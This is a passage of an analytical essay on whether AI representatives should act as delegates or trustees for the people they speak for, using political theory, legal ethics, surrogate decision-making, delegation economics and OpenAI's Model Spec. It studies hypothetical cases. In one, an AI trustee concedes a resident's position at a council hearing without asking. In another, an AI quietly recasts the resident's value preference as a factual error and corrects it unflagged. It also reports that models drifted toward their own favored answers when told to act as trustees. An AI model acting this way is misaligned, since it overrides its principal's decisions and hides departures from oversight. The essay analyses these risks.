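Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys for an initial period (ten orders in their simulation). After each order, it estimates the person's weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to take the ordered action. For the kind of estimate they use, the weights should nearly always do so if the robot's list of features is complete. If they often don't, the list is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and just as well when none were. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

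This defense of the trustee is more limited than the basic theorem suggests. The robot in the model also has no values of its own, so although it can misunderstand the person, it does not drift toward a favored answer. Language models did drift this way when prompted to vote as trustees.

### Voting as a better-informed investor would

Shareholder voting is a more practical setting for an AI trustee. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the shareholder votes. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy from a menu, but only 2 percent of eligible investors did so in a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative.

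The representative would learn from the investor's background, answers about specific policies and open-ended explanations. For each proposal, it would estimate the probability that the investor would vote yes. The fund would multiply each probability by the investor's share of the money and add the results. If an investor with 70 percent of the money has a 0.4 probability of voting yes, and another with 30 percent has a 0.9 probability, estimated support is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. The fund could then cast either 55 percent of its votes in favor or all of them.

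So far this representative is a delegate, and Fulay and colleagues call it one. As models improve, it could become a trustee by estimating how the investor would vote with much more time and knowledge, an idea the proposal takes from Yudkowsky. If an investor generally supports climate measures but makes exceptions for their own industry, a delegate would try to reproduce that pattern, while a trustee would read the whole measure and ask whether the exception still makes sense to someone who understands its consequences.

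The delegate version is much easier to test, because researchers can ask investors to vote on real proposals and compare their votes with the AI's predictions. A trustee has to predict how investors would vote after weeks of study, and nobody casts that vote. Researchers could give a sample of investors the time and the documents, but that would test the method only for people willing to do the reading. Fulay and colleagues recognize the danger of imposing a single "correct" preference, and suggest that an AI show investors the conclusions they might reach and let them accept or reject these. An investor who accepts or rejects a conclusion is making the decision, which makes the AI more of an adviser than a trustee.

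### Judgment without elections

Burke could claim so much independence partly because Bristol could get rid of him. By 1780, voters objected to his rare visits and to his positions on Irish trade, imprisonment for debt and the rights of Catholics. In the Guildhall speech, Burke answered each complaint, asked voters to judge his conduct as a whole, and offered to retire from the contest if his supporters wished. According to the editor's introduction to his 1774 speech, he could not win, so he withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Bristol could end his trusteeship over its affairs, though it couldn't remove him from Parliament.

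The main objection to an AI trustee is that it would have the independence Burke claimed for representatives without having to answer for its decisions. A trustee asks people to accept decisions they disagree with because they may approve of them later. If people can never find out what the trustee did, or can't do anything about it, their later approval has no effect. The trustee may then serve its own interests, or its maker's, while claiming to use its judgment.

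Yet societies give some officials power without elections. In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole asked when this is sensible. In their model, someone must choose between two actions in each of two periods. The public thinks one action is better and is right with probability p, which is at least one half. An official knows which action is better for the public. With probability π, also at least one half, the official shares the public's interests. Otherwise the official prefers the action that is worse for the public.

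Maskin and Tirole compare three systems for making two decisions, one in each of two periods. The public can decide for itself, leave both decisions to a "judge" whom it cannot remove, or elect a "politician" who must run again after the first period. If the politician cares more about keeping the job than about making the right choice, and voters cannot yet tell whether the first decision was right, the politician picks the popular action, which Maskin and Tirole call pandering. In the second period the politician follows personal preference because there is no further election. The table applies their formulas to two invented questions, a technical one that the public knows little about and a familiar one that it knows a lot about. The scores are the expected number of right decisions out of two.

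| Who decides | Formula | Technical question (p = 0.6, π = 0.8) | Familiar question (p = 0.9, π = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 2p | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| A judge | 2π | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| A politician who panders | p + π | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| A politician who cares little about keeping office | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.63 | 1.39 |
| A politician who expects voters to learn the result soon | 1 + π | 1.80 | 1.60 |

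The judge does better than the pandering politician whenever π is greater than p, that is, when the official is more likely to be loyal than the public's first opinion is to be right. A politician who cares little about keeping office does better than the judge, because voters can use the first decision to remove someone who seems to have different interests. Quick feedback helps even more, because a disloyal politician who wants to stay in office has a reason to choose well if voters are likely enough to learn whether the first decision was right.

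Maskin and Tirole also consider an official who must make an effort to become informed. A judge is more likely to make that effort, because a politician who acts on unwelcome information may lose office. Their case for unaccountable officials is therefore strongest on technical questions, where the public knows little, information is hard to obtain and results take a long time to appear. They also argue that unaccountable officials can protect minorities from majorities, but this reason does not apply when an AI has only one principal.

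An AI trustee that nobody can remove resembles the judge, while one trained to keep its users happy resembles the pandering politician. The trustee's defender can therefore argue that accountability is sometimes harmful. But the judge in the model knows the right answer and may only be disloyal. An AI can be wrong about the facts, the principal's interests or both, so π has to cover all these errors. Maskin and Tirole also class questions of basic values as familiar ones, on which p is high. If the resident values a settled community above growth, the case for letting a judge overrule them is weak. Even where unaccountable officials should decide, the model gives them less discretion than elected ones, because the public cannot judge them by their decisions and replace them.

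### What could replace elections

A principal could review and revoke what the AI has done. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tested this on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. While the user is away, it can join discussions, write an opinion in the user's name, and rank statements that the whole group might accept. The user can edit or withdraw anything the agent has written, which updates the group's result. A weekly email shows the user an action that may have misrepresented them.

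Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site ever used this power to revise one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and colleagues found signs that the agents needed checking. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 and 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Correcting the notes changed only later opinions, so a very active agent could leave many mistakes for its user to find. In many settings, revocation also has a deadline. The resident can't withdraw a concession after the council has relied on it and voted.

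An independent audit requires less of the principal. Maskin and Tirole discuss evaluation boards such as the US General Accounting Office, which examined the work of government and published its findings. In their model, such a board raises the chance that voters learn whether a decision was right. They suggest that the board should not face elections, since it might then pander too. An auditor of AI representatives could compare hundreds of statements with the instructions behind them and find a shared slant that no single resident would notice. Trustees would be harder to audit than delegates. A delegate that departs from its instructions appears to be at fault, but a trustee may have a good reason to do so, and the auditor needs some standard of the principal's interests to tell. An audit also achieves little unless someone can use it to correct or replace the AI.

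Principals might do that by changing providers, the closest equivalent to voting a representative out. This works only if websites and other services accept the AI that the principal prefers. According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), the law has not settled whether an account holder may choose which automated agent exercises the rights that come with the account. If a bank or a shareholder platform admits only its own agent, customers can't switch agents without also leaving the bank or platform.

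Competition could also encourage pandering. A company that wants to keep its subscribers is much like a politician who wants to be reelected. The resident can easily tell whether a statement was pleasant to read, but may never learn whether a different one would have persuaded the council. Maskin and Tirole predict pandering under these conditions, and suggest that newspapers and television networks already pander to audiences who like to see their prejudices confirmed. The freedom to switch works better when users can learn from an audit how well each AI has served people like them.

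### The trustee's reply

A defender of the AI trustee can object that these comparisons assume a principal who pays attention. Most fund investors do not vote, and a manager who knows little about their wishes already uses judgment on their behalf. Fulay and colleagues would have the AI tell investors how it voted and why, and let them correct it. Even if few read the explanations, investors would have more control than they do now. This defense is weaker where AI replaces a person's own participation. Fulay and colleagues warn that people who hand over complex decisions may gradually lose the understanding they need to supervise those decisions.

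Delegates need supervision too, because a delegate can misread its instructions or covertly slant a statement, and someone who never checks a trustee's work will probably not check a delegate's. The accountability objection therefore applies to unsupervised AI representatives of both kinds. It applies more strongly to trustees, because a delegate's principal can at least compare what the delegate said with what it was told to say.

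The trustee can answer this by accepting narrower powers. It could depart from instructions only where the principal would readily agree after a short explanation, report each departure promptly, and follow the instructions if the principal has heard its reasons and still disagrees. It could also begin with strict obedience, as Milli and colleagues propose, and gain more discretion as its predictions prove accurate. In a conflict over the value of immigration, this trustee would have to defer to the resident.

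A trustee would still differ from a delegate when there is no time to ask the resident. Suppose the council amends the resolution during the hearing so that it covers only nurses for the city's understaffed hospital. A delegate would read the statement as written, or tell the council that it has no instructions on the amendment. A trustee might reason that the resident objected in their notes to rapid population growth, that a few dozen nurses would not cause any, and that the resident relies on the hospital. It could then tell the council that the resident no longer opposes the resolution. If the resident had another objection that wasn't in the notes, the trustee would have publicly conceded the resident's position, and the council could vote before the resident found out.

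## Views that vary the AI's discretion with the question

The amendment about nurses raises two questions. The first is whether a few dozen nurses would noticeably add to the city's population, which the AI can calculate during the meeting. The second is whether the resident would still object, which depends on what the resident cares about, and the AI can only guess at that. Several traditions would give a representative wide discretion over the first question and very little over the second. An AI that followed them might tell the council that the amendment would bring few people to the city, but that it has no instructions from the resident about accepting it.

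### Switching roles, or already agreeing

In the late 1950s, the political scientists John Wahlke, Heinz Eulau, William Buchanan and LeRoy Ferguson interviewed members of four American state legislatures about how they saw their job. *The Legislative System* (1962) reported that more legislators described themselves as trustees than as delegates, but that a sizable group, which it called politicos, described themselves as both. A politico may follow the district's wishes on one bill and private judgment on the next, or try to reconcile the two on a single bill.

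The label describes what legislators do, but not when they should switch between the two roles. A legislator could switch depending on how closely voters are watching, which helps the legislator keep a seat but doesn't necessarily serve the voters. An AI that did the same would obey a resident who reads every draft but follow its own judgment when speaking for one who doesn't. The approach is defensible only if the AI switches for a reason that the person it speaks for would accept.

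Mansbridge's alternative to sanctions is to choose a representative who already wants what the voters want, which removes the need to switch between acting as a delegate and acting as a trustee. In *Rethinking Representation* (2003), she called such representatives gyroscopic because their own principles and common sense guide them without pressure from voters. The representative uses independent judgment, as a trustee does, but the voters expect that judgment to match their own.

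Even if the resident finds a model whose answers match their views on migration, its answers on housing may not match, and the council may ask about both. A politician's convictions also tend to last longer than a single term, whereas a deployer can replace the model behind an app overnight and keep the app's name, which would give the resident a different representative.

### The client's aims and the lawyer's means

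American legal ethics rules divide authority between lawyer and client by the type of decision. Under Rule 1.2 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which US states base their own rules, a lawyer must follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the case and consult the client about the means. Under the same rule, the client decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

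The lawyer chooses most of the means, but not all. According to the official comment on the rule, clients normally defer to their lawyers on technical, legal and tactical matters, while lawyers usually defer to clients on how much to spend and on harm to other people. Those are also questions about means, but they call for a value judgment more than legal skill. Under the rule, representing a client does not endorse the client's political or moral views, so a lawyer can argue a case wholeheartedly without sharing the client's opinions.

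Two US Supreme Court decisions show how far a lawyer's authority extends and how far the client's does. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the Court held that a lawyer handling an appeal need not raise every reasonable argument the client wants, because picking the strongest ones is part of the lawyer's skill. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the Court sided with the client. Robert McCoy, on trial for killing three members of his estranged wife's family, insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The jury sentenced him to death anyway. The Court ordered a new trial because maintaining innocence is an objective of the defense, and the client decides the objectives.

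At the hearing, the resident would decide to oppose the resolution and choose the grounds, while the AI would choose the order of the arguments, the examples and the wording. *McCoy* suggests a limit on that freedom. The AI might expect the council to be more sympathetic if the statement first concedes that immigration has enriched the city. But if the resident doesn't believe that, the concession publicly gives up part of their position, even if the AI regards it as a tactic. A lawyer who finds a client's aim repugnant may sometimes withdraw, but may not stay on and quietly argue for a different aim.

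### Principals who cannot answer

When a patient is unconscious or can no longer reason about their care, doctors in the United States usually look first for instructions the patient left. If these don't settle the matter, a surrogate, often a relative, tries to choose as the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values to do this, the surrogate chooses whatever would benefit the patient most. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this order in *Deciding for Others* (1989).

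The order matters most when the patient's values are unusual. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion to survive but was a committed Jehovah's Witness who opposed transfusions. Substituted judgment requires the surrogate to refuse the transfusion, while a standard based on medical benefit would favor it. In English law, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires every decision made for the person to be in their best interests, but the decision-maker must consider the person's wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. Surrogates often predict patients' wishes wrongly, but this doesn't show that they should try to apply someone else's values.

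Substituted judgment requires some evidence of what the person thinks. In the *Saikewicz* case of 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts asked whether a 67-year-old man with leukemia would have chosen chemotherapy. He had a profound intellectual disability and had never been able to make such a decision. The court approved withholding treatment because it concluded that he would have wanted this. Critics replied that nobody could know this about someone who had never formed a view on such matters. An AI that has read only two sentences of notes from a new user has a similar problem if it claims to know what the user thinks about nurses.

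Unlike these patients, the resident can still decide, so the AI should ask before it predicts. If the council won't wait, the AI can admit that it doesn't know the resident's view, an option that a doctor with a bleeding patient doesn't have.

### When discretion helps

These traditions all weigh the principal's ignorance against the representative's mistakes and different values. Economists who study delegation inside organizations have made this comparison precise. Their central works include Bengt Holmström's *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984) and Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). A simple version of the argument uses only three quantities.

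Let x be the action the principal would choose with full knowledge of the facts. Acting on the principal's present view misses x because the principal doesn't know some of those facts. Suppose these misses average zero and have variance σ². A representative with discretion chooses x + b + e instead. The constant b is the distance between the representative's values and the principal's, and e is the representative's own error, which averages zero and has variance s². If the harm from a miss is the square of its size, the expected harm from discretion is:

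E[(b + e)²] = b² + 2b·E[e] + E[e²] = b² + s²

The middle term vanishes because the errors average zero. Discretion therefore helps only when

b² + s² < σ²

Dessein assumed an expert who knows the facts exactly, which makes s zero. An AI can be mistaken, so the condition needs the s² term. In the older debate, defenders of the trustee emphasize σ², the harm from ignorance, while defenders of the delegate emphasize b² and s². For Mansbridge's gyroscopic representative, b is close to zero.

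Suppose the resident wants the statement to name a limit on how many newcomers the city should accept each year. The limit depends on how many homes are vacant, a factual question, and on how many of those homes the city should keep for people who already live there, a question about values. The table measures misses in hundreds of newcomers, and all the numbers are invented.

| Question | Harm from following the resident (σ²) | Harm from the AI's different values (b²) | Harm from the AI's errors (s²) | Total harm from discretion |
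|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many homes are vacant? | 10² = 100 | 2² = 4 | 3² = 9 | 13 |
| How many should the city keep for current residents? | 2² = 4 | 6² = 36 | 4² = 16 | 52 |

The resident knows the number of vacant homes only roughly, and their error is typically large enough to change the limit by 1,000 people. The AI has read the city's housing survey and estimates the number much more accurately, though it leans slightly high. On this question, b could grow to about 9.5 before discretion did more harm than good. On the other question, the resident knows their own mind well, and relying on the AI's judgment would cause thirteen times as much harm as following the resident's.

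On the question of how many homes to keep, even an AI with exactly the resident's values (b = 0) would do worse than one that followed the resident, because its errors alone would produce a loss of 16, compared with 4. Choosing a like-minded AI, as Mansbridge's voters choose a like-minded politician, removes one source of harm but does not make the AI good at guessing what a particular person thinks.

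In the hearing, the condition lets the AI use the survey's figure for vacant homes but requires it to keep the resident's view of who should get them. In practice, nobody can measure σ, b and s directly. Fulay and colleagues' experiment, in which models voted for more immigration when told to act as trustees, suggests that b may be large on this topic. The condition is more useful as a list of what a deployer should try to measure before giving a model discretion.

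### Advice, limits and honesty

A good delegate would share the housing survey with the resident before the hearing, which reduces σ² directly and weakens the case for discretion. Dessein showed that this solution can fail when the expert wants a different outcome from the principal. The expert then has a reason to slant the advice, and a principal who suspects a slant will discount it. Useful information gets lost, and the principal might do better to let the expert decide.

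In a standard example, the best action for the principal is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expert knows the best action but prefers one 0.2 higher. The table gives the expected harm to the principal under five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| The principal decides without advice | 0.083 |
| The principal decides after advice that the expert can slant | 0.061 |
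| The expert decides freely | 0.040 |
| The expert decides, but can't go above 0.8 | 0.029 |
| The expert reports honestly and the principal decides | 0 |

In this example, letting the expert choose freely works better than relying on slanted advice whenever that advice could convey any information. Free choice is no longer better than deciding without advice once the gap in values exceeds about 0.29. Holmström studied arrangements like the ceiling, where the principal lets the expert choose within a range. A ceiling works because it rules out the choices in which the expert's preference would do the most damage. The resident could set one by letting the AI name any limit up to 2,000 newcomers.

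Honest advice is better still, but economists usually leave it out because they assume that experts pursue their own goals. A developer has some ability to train a model to report facts honestly even when its values favor a different outcome. If the training works, the resident gets the AI's knowledge without its values. The resident therefore has more to gain from making the AI's advice honest than from giving the AI more freedom to decide. The risk is that the AI's values also influence which facts it mentions and how it describes them, in which case the resident may trust its advice more than they should.

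### OpenAI's answer

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies heavily on advice. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use their wider room for judgment while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". The company reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

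The chain of command now belongs to the part on faithfulness to intent. Each principle has one of five levels of authority, which a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), sets out in detail:

- *Root* principles hold whatever anyone writes in the conversation.
- *System* principles are OpenAI's to adjust, for example for younger users, and neither deployers nor users can change them.
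- *Developer* principles give way to instructions from deployers, whom OpenAI calls developers.
- *User* principles give way when a user explicitly asks.
- *Guidelines* give way even without a request, if the context makes the user's preference clear.

OpenAI wants to put as many principles as possible at the lowest level of authority, to give users the most freedom. But the model should still set objectivity aside only when explicitly asked. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should not take a side merely because it thinks the user wants to hear that side.

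OpenAI rejects both literal obedience and the full trustee role. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), the company argues that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users didn't foresee, but a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgment with its own. If a user may later regret an angry email, the model can say so before sending it, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

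In one of the document's examples, a user who once asked the AI not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, the AI breaks the rules whether it simply places the order or flatly refuses. It should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait a little. This resembles Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolating what a person would want, except that the AI asks a question instead of acting on its prediction.

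The new rules on context would also have changed the trustee's behavior at the hearing. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains that an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. If the resident's instruction was to oppose the resolution in any form, the AI could not use an inference from old conversations as a reason to support the amended version. The AI must also consider who will read or hear what it writes. In one example, the model drafts a message to a user's colleagues and must not mention a pregnancy that the user disclosed earlier. An AI that told the council how much the resident relies on the local hospital could make the same mistake.

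OpenAI's position is close to the lawyer's division. Except where the hard rules apply, the user sets the aims, and the model has discretion over the means and over gaps in the instructions but should ask when a mistake would be serious. KIberblick gives the example of an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user when a payee's bank details have changed.

Mowshowitz considers the chain of command essentially unchanged and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help in difficult cases. The lava cake example supports the complaint, because the AI can ask the user. The council hearing is harder because the AI may have to respond before it can ask anyone. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document.

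### What people say they want

Research on what citizens want from legislators gives no single answer either. In *Representing Red and Blue* (2012), David Barker and Christopher Carman found that Democrats in the United States were more likely to want legislators to follow public opinion, and Republicans to want them to follow their own principles. From a national survey and focus groups, John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse concluded in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans have little wish to take part in more political decisions and would leave them to others, so long as those people don't enrich themselves at the public's expense. Such citizens care more about b than about σ, since they will tolerate a representative who decides without them but not one whose interests differ from theirs.

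People's wishes for AI also vary with the task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Participants considered tasks from nine areas of life and rated how much of each task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all). Average ratings were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). Only 15 percent of all answers favored handing over the entire task, compared with 25 percent of answers about communication.

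Many participants also described how they wanted the AI to work. About 48 percent of the usable descriptions asked it to carry out the task itself, and 66 percent asked for help or collaboration, with some asking for both. One participant wanted the AI to find a time for an appointment but to "ask for my approval before confirming" it. Wheeler and colleagues emphasize this wish to delegate the work but keep the final say. But only 8.8 percent of the descriptions explicitly asked for review, approval or the power to override. Participants who didn't ask may have taken that power for granted or not thought about it.

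The survey can't test the condition b² + s² < σ² directly, because it grouped tasks by area of life and not by whether they depended on facts or values. Its participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, and 62 percent reported a positive attitude toward it. Trust was strongly associated with willingness to delegate. After adjustment for other factors, each additional point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 more points of desired automation. Concern about privacy had no such association.

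In a smaller experiment, reported in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain. They showed each person advice from three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare for work. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values seemed to favor and appealed to those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the person valued less. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

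When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the third advisor 40 percent of the time, the first 31 percent and the second 29 percent. Some may have wanted to be challenged by someone who shared their priorities. But Park and colleagues inferred each participant's favored option from the questionnaire rather than asking for it, so the third advisor may sometimes have recommended what the participant wanted.

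Participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment or screening job candidates. They no longer preferred the third advisor, and no other took a clear lead. The larger change was that they more often wanted no AI at all, declining every advisor in 38 percent of choices about whom to let act for them, compared with 12 percent of choices about whom to consult on the same tasks. When the AI would draft a message that they could edit before it was sent, they declined every advisor in 27 percent of choices, though the drafting tasks were different.

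So participants often refused to let even an advisor built around their own values act for them. They may have doubted its competence, since they had to choose without seeing how it would handle the new task, or they may have wanted to do certain things themselves. Participants with stronger preferences between the competing values were also more likely to decline a draft (41 percent of the top third did, compared with 16 percent of the bottom third). This result was exploratory and the choices were hypothetical, but it fits the housing example, in which a resident who is sure what they want has little to gain from the AI's judgment.

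### Who classifies the question

A rule that depends on the type of question gives power to whoever classifies the question. McCoy's lawyer could treat the admission as a tactic, and so as a decision for the lawyer, while McCoy saw it as the central issue of the trial. A politico can likewise defend any unpopular vote by saying that the issue called for judgment.

An AI may classify questions to suit its own leanings. Suppose a resident writes in their notes that the city has no room for more people. An AI that favors immigration could read this as a mistaken claim about vacant homes and correct it. But the resident may have meant that they like the city at its present size, a preference that a housing survey can't refute. The change would look like a factual correction, and the AI might not flag it as a departure from the instructions.

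The earlier numbers give an idea of how accurately the AI has to classify questions. If nine out of ten questions are like the one about how many homes to keep, and one is like the question about how many are vacant, a strict delegate causes average harm of 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6. An AI that uses discretion only on factual questions, and never confuses the two types, causes 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 13 = 4.9. Each value question that it mistakes for a factual one adds 48, so if it makes this mistake with probability q, average harm is 4.9 + 0.9 × 48q = 4.9 + 43.2q. The AI therefore serves the resident better than a strict delegate as long as it misclassifies less than about a fifth of the value questions. This margin shrinks quickly if factual questions are less common or the lean is stronger.

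A strict delegate also has to interpret what its instructions cover, and one that warns its principal about errors must decide what counts as an error. But mistakes in these judgments usually have smaller consequences. A mistaken warning wastes a minute of the resident's time, while a mistaken correction at the hearing attributes to the resident a statement they didn't make.

Lawyers limit the problem with a list of decisions that belong to the client. Accepting a settlement is on the list, so nobody has to debate whether it is an aim or a means. When a dispute falls outside the list, as McCoy's did, a court can decide it, although the ruling may come too late to help. The limits that a resident sets before the hearing can serve the same purpose as the list. If the AI can't confidently classify a question, it could treat it as a question about values. It could also tell the resident before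 the hearing which corrections it plans to make, so that they are much harder to misrepresent afterwards.

OpenAI writes the general rules for its models. In October 2026, it moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now waive it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reported an AI model's assessment that it would make little practical difference. OpenAI recorded the move in a public changelog, so outsiders could see it and object, but they had no vote on it.

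In March 2026, OpenAI gave a good reason not to leave such classifications to the model. "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics, the company wrote, and without published rules people would have nothing specific to dispute. The same reasoning supports letting the resident, rather than OpenAI, decide which questions about their statement to reserve for themselves. But the resident can reserve only the questions they foresee. When a council member asks about something else and the resident can't be reached, the AI must either stay silent or predict the resident's answer, and the value of its discretion then depends on the size of s.

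## How well representatives know what their principals think

In the housing example, s stood for the representative's own error, which counted against discretion even when the AI shared the resident's values. A delegate also makes such errors when it has to guess what the principal wants. The resident's notes leave fairly little to guess, but a legislator's constituents send no instructions on most bills. The political proxy that Schneier and Sanders describe would likewise vote on questions its owner had never considered. If representatives usually guess right, the delegate view can apply to much of politics. If they don't, a representative who sincerely tries to follow the principal's wishes may act on a mistaken idea of them.

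### What politicians believe about their districts

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, compared American politicians' beliefs about opinion in their districts with residents' survey answers. In October 2014 they asked candidates for state legislatures, many of them sitting members, what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." About 1,800 replied, roughly one in five of those invited. The residents' answers came from a survey that had put nearly identical statements to 56,200 people.

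| Policy | Residents who agreed (%) | Politicians' average guess (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84 | 48 |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57 | 39 |
| Abortion always available as a matter of choice | 55 | 46 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57 | 50 |
| Legal status for illegal immigrants with jobs and no felony convictions | 46 | 37 |
| Police questioning of anyone they think may be in the country illegally | 38 | 50 |
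| Religious exemptions for employers and insurers from covering birth control | 44 | 47 |

On all seven issues, politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were. Politicians who are unsure might guess a number near 50%, which could explain some of the error on background checks but not the error on legal status for immigrants, where the average guess was further from 50% than the true figure. Both Democrats and Republicans made this mistake, Republicans more so. A pilot survey in 2012, which also asked about health care and welfare, found the same pattern.

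The politicians knew a lot about how districts differ. Those from more liberal districts gave more liberal estimates, and the relationship was strong on every issue. But the estimates as a whole were shifted to the right, and averaging them does not remove that shift, just as averaging many statements from one model does not remove the lean they share.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that the shift is partly due to which people politicians hear from, a problem that Warren Miller and Donald Stokes pointed out in 1963. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39 percent more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans. This evidence is only suggestive. Researchers who later interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland also found a conservative bias, which an explanation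 specific to American politics can't account for.

An AI that speaks for one person has fewer views to work out than a representative of a whole district. But it may fill gaps in that person's instructions with what it has learned about people in general, and it learned much of that from people who write a lot online.

### Giving legislators the numbers

If legislators misjudge their districts because they lack information, a good poll should help. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico and reported the results in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011). They surveyed 10,690 people about spending proposals, including a one-time tax rebate, that the governor had put to a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much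 more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

*Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (Kalla and Porter, 2020) reports nothing comparable from two field experiments. Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 state legislators to visit a website with estimates of opinion in their districts. Only 11 percent visited in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second, and those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

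The first experiment covered eight issues, including abortion, immigration and background checks for gun purchases. Each legislator could see figures on four of them, chosen at random. Some saw figures for their own district, while a comparison group saw only figures for their region of the country. In a later survey, legislators misjudged their constituents' support by an average of 18 percentage points on issues where they had seen district figures, 18 where they had seen no figures, and 16 where they had seen regional ones. Only about 57 of the legislators who visited the site answered this survey, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to six points.

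The results differ partly because the legislators received the information in different ways. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators figures on proposals that were about to come to a vote. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to log in to a website, which most never did, and often no vote was expected. Republicans, who accounted for much of the error in Broockman and Skovron's survey, were less likely to log in than Democrats (8 percent versus 14 percent).

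That doesn't explain why the legislators who did look learned so little. The subject probably matters. Few legislators would have had firm beliefs about what their voters thought of a one-time rebate, but they had been hearing from activists about guns and abortion for years. Kalla and Porter also suggest that legislators may care less about the district as a whole than about its most influential members, or may follow their national party. Butler and Nickerson measured real votes, while Kalla and Porter measured survey answers. Legislators' answers about how they would vote didn't change either.

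I think a poll helps a legislator who receives it shortly before a decision and has not already settled on an answer, though New Mexico is only one case, on one set of proposals. An AI can meet the first condition more easily, since software can give the model the resident's notes every time it answers a question. It is less certain to meet the second, because the model may also have built-in assumptions about what people like the resident think, and these may still affect its answers even when it has the notes.

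### Families who guess for patients

Close acquaintance does not make prediction reliable either. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates who would decide for them, mostly relatives, tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Random guesses on yes-or-no questions would be right half the time.

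Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than others. Surrogates who had already discussed treatment with the patient did no better either, which is more surprising because the obvious remedy is to advise families to have that conversation. Substituted judgment therefore often produces a choice the patient would not have made.

### Predicting how someone would vote

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, tested whether language models could stand in for people who don't vote. They used records of real voters from three American national elections and from a 2023 vote in Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents chose local projects to fund from a public budget. For each voter, a model received a description that could include age, education, political views and priorities, and then filled in a ballot. The researchers counted how often the model's ballot and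 the person's own ballot agreed on which of two options was better.

In the American elections, where voters chose between two candidates, the match was 84.5 percent. In Aarau it was about 28 percent for a hypothetical ballot that residents had filled in beforehand, and about 6 percent for the real one. The American figure is less impressive than it looks, because the descriptions included the voters' ideology, which largely predicts the vote in a two-party contest. A conventional neural network using the same traits did slightly better than the language models. The language models were also much less capable than today's, so the Aarau figures are probably too low for current systems.

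Leaving out voters' stated project priorities reduced the match by 18.1 percent, the largest drop, while leaving out their political interests reduced it by only 3.5 percent. If this holds elsewhere, an AI trying to predict a resident's view of a housing plan should ask about housing before it asks which party they support.

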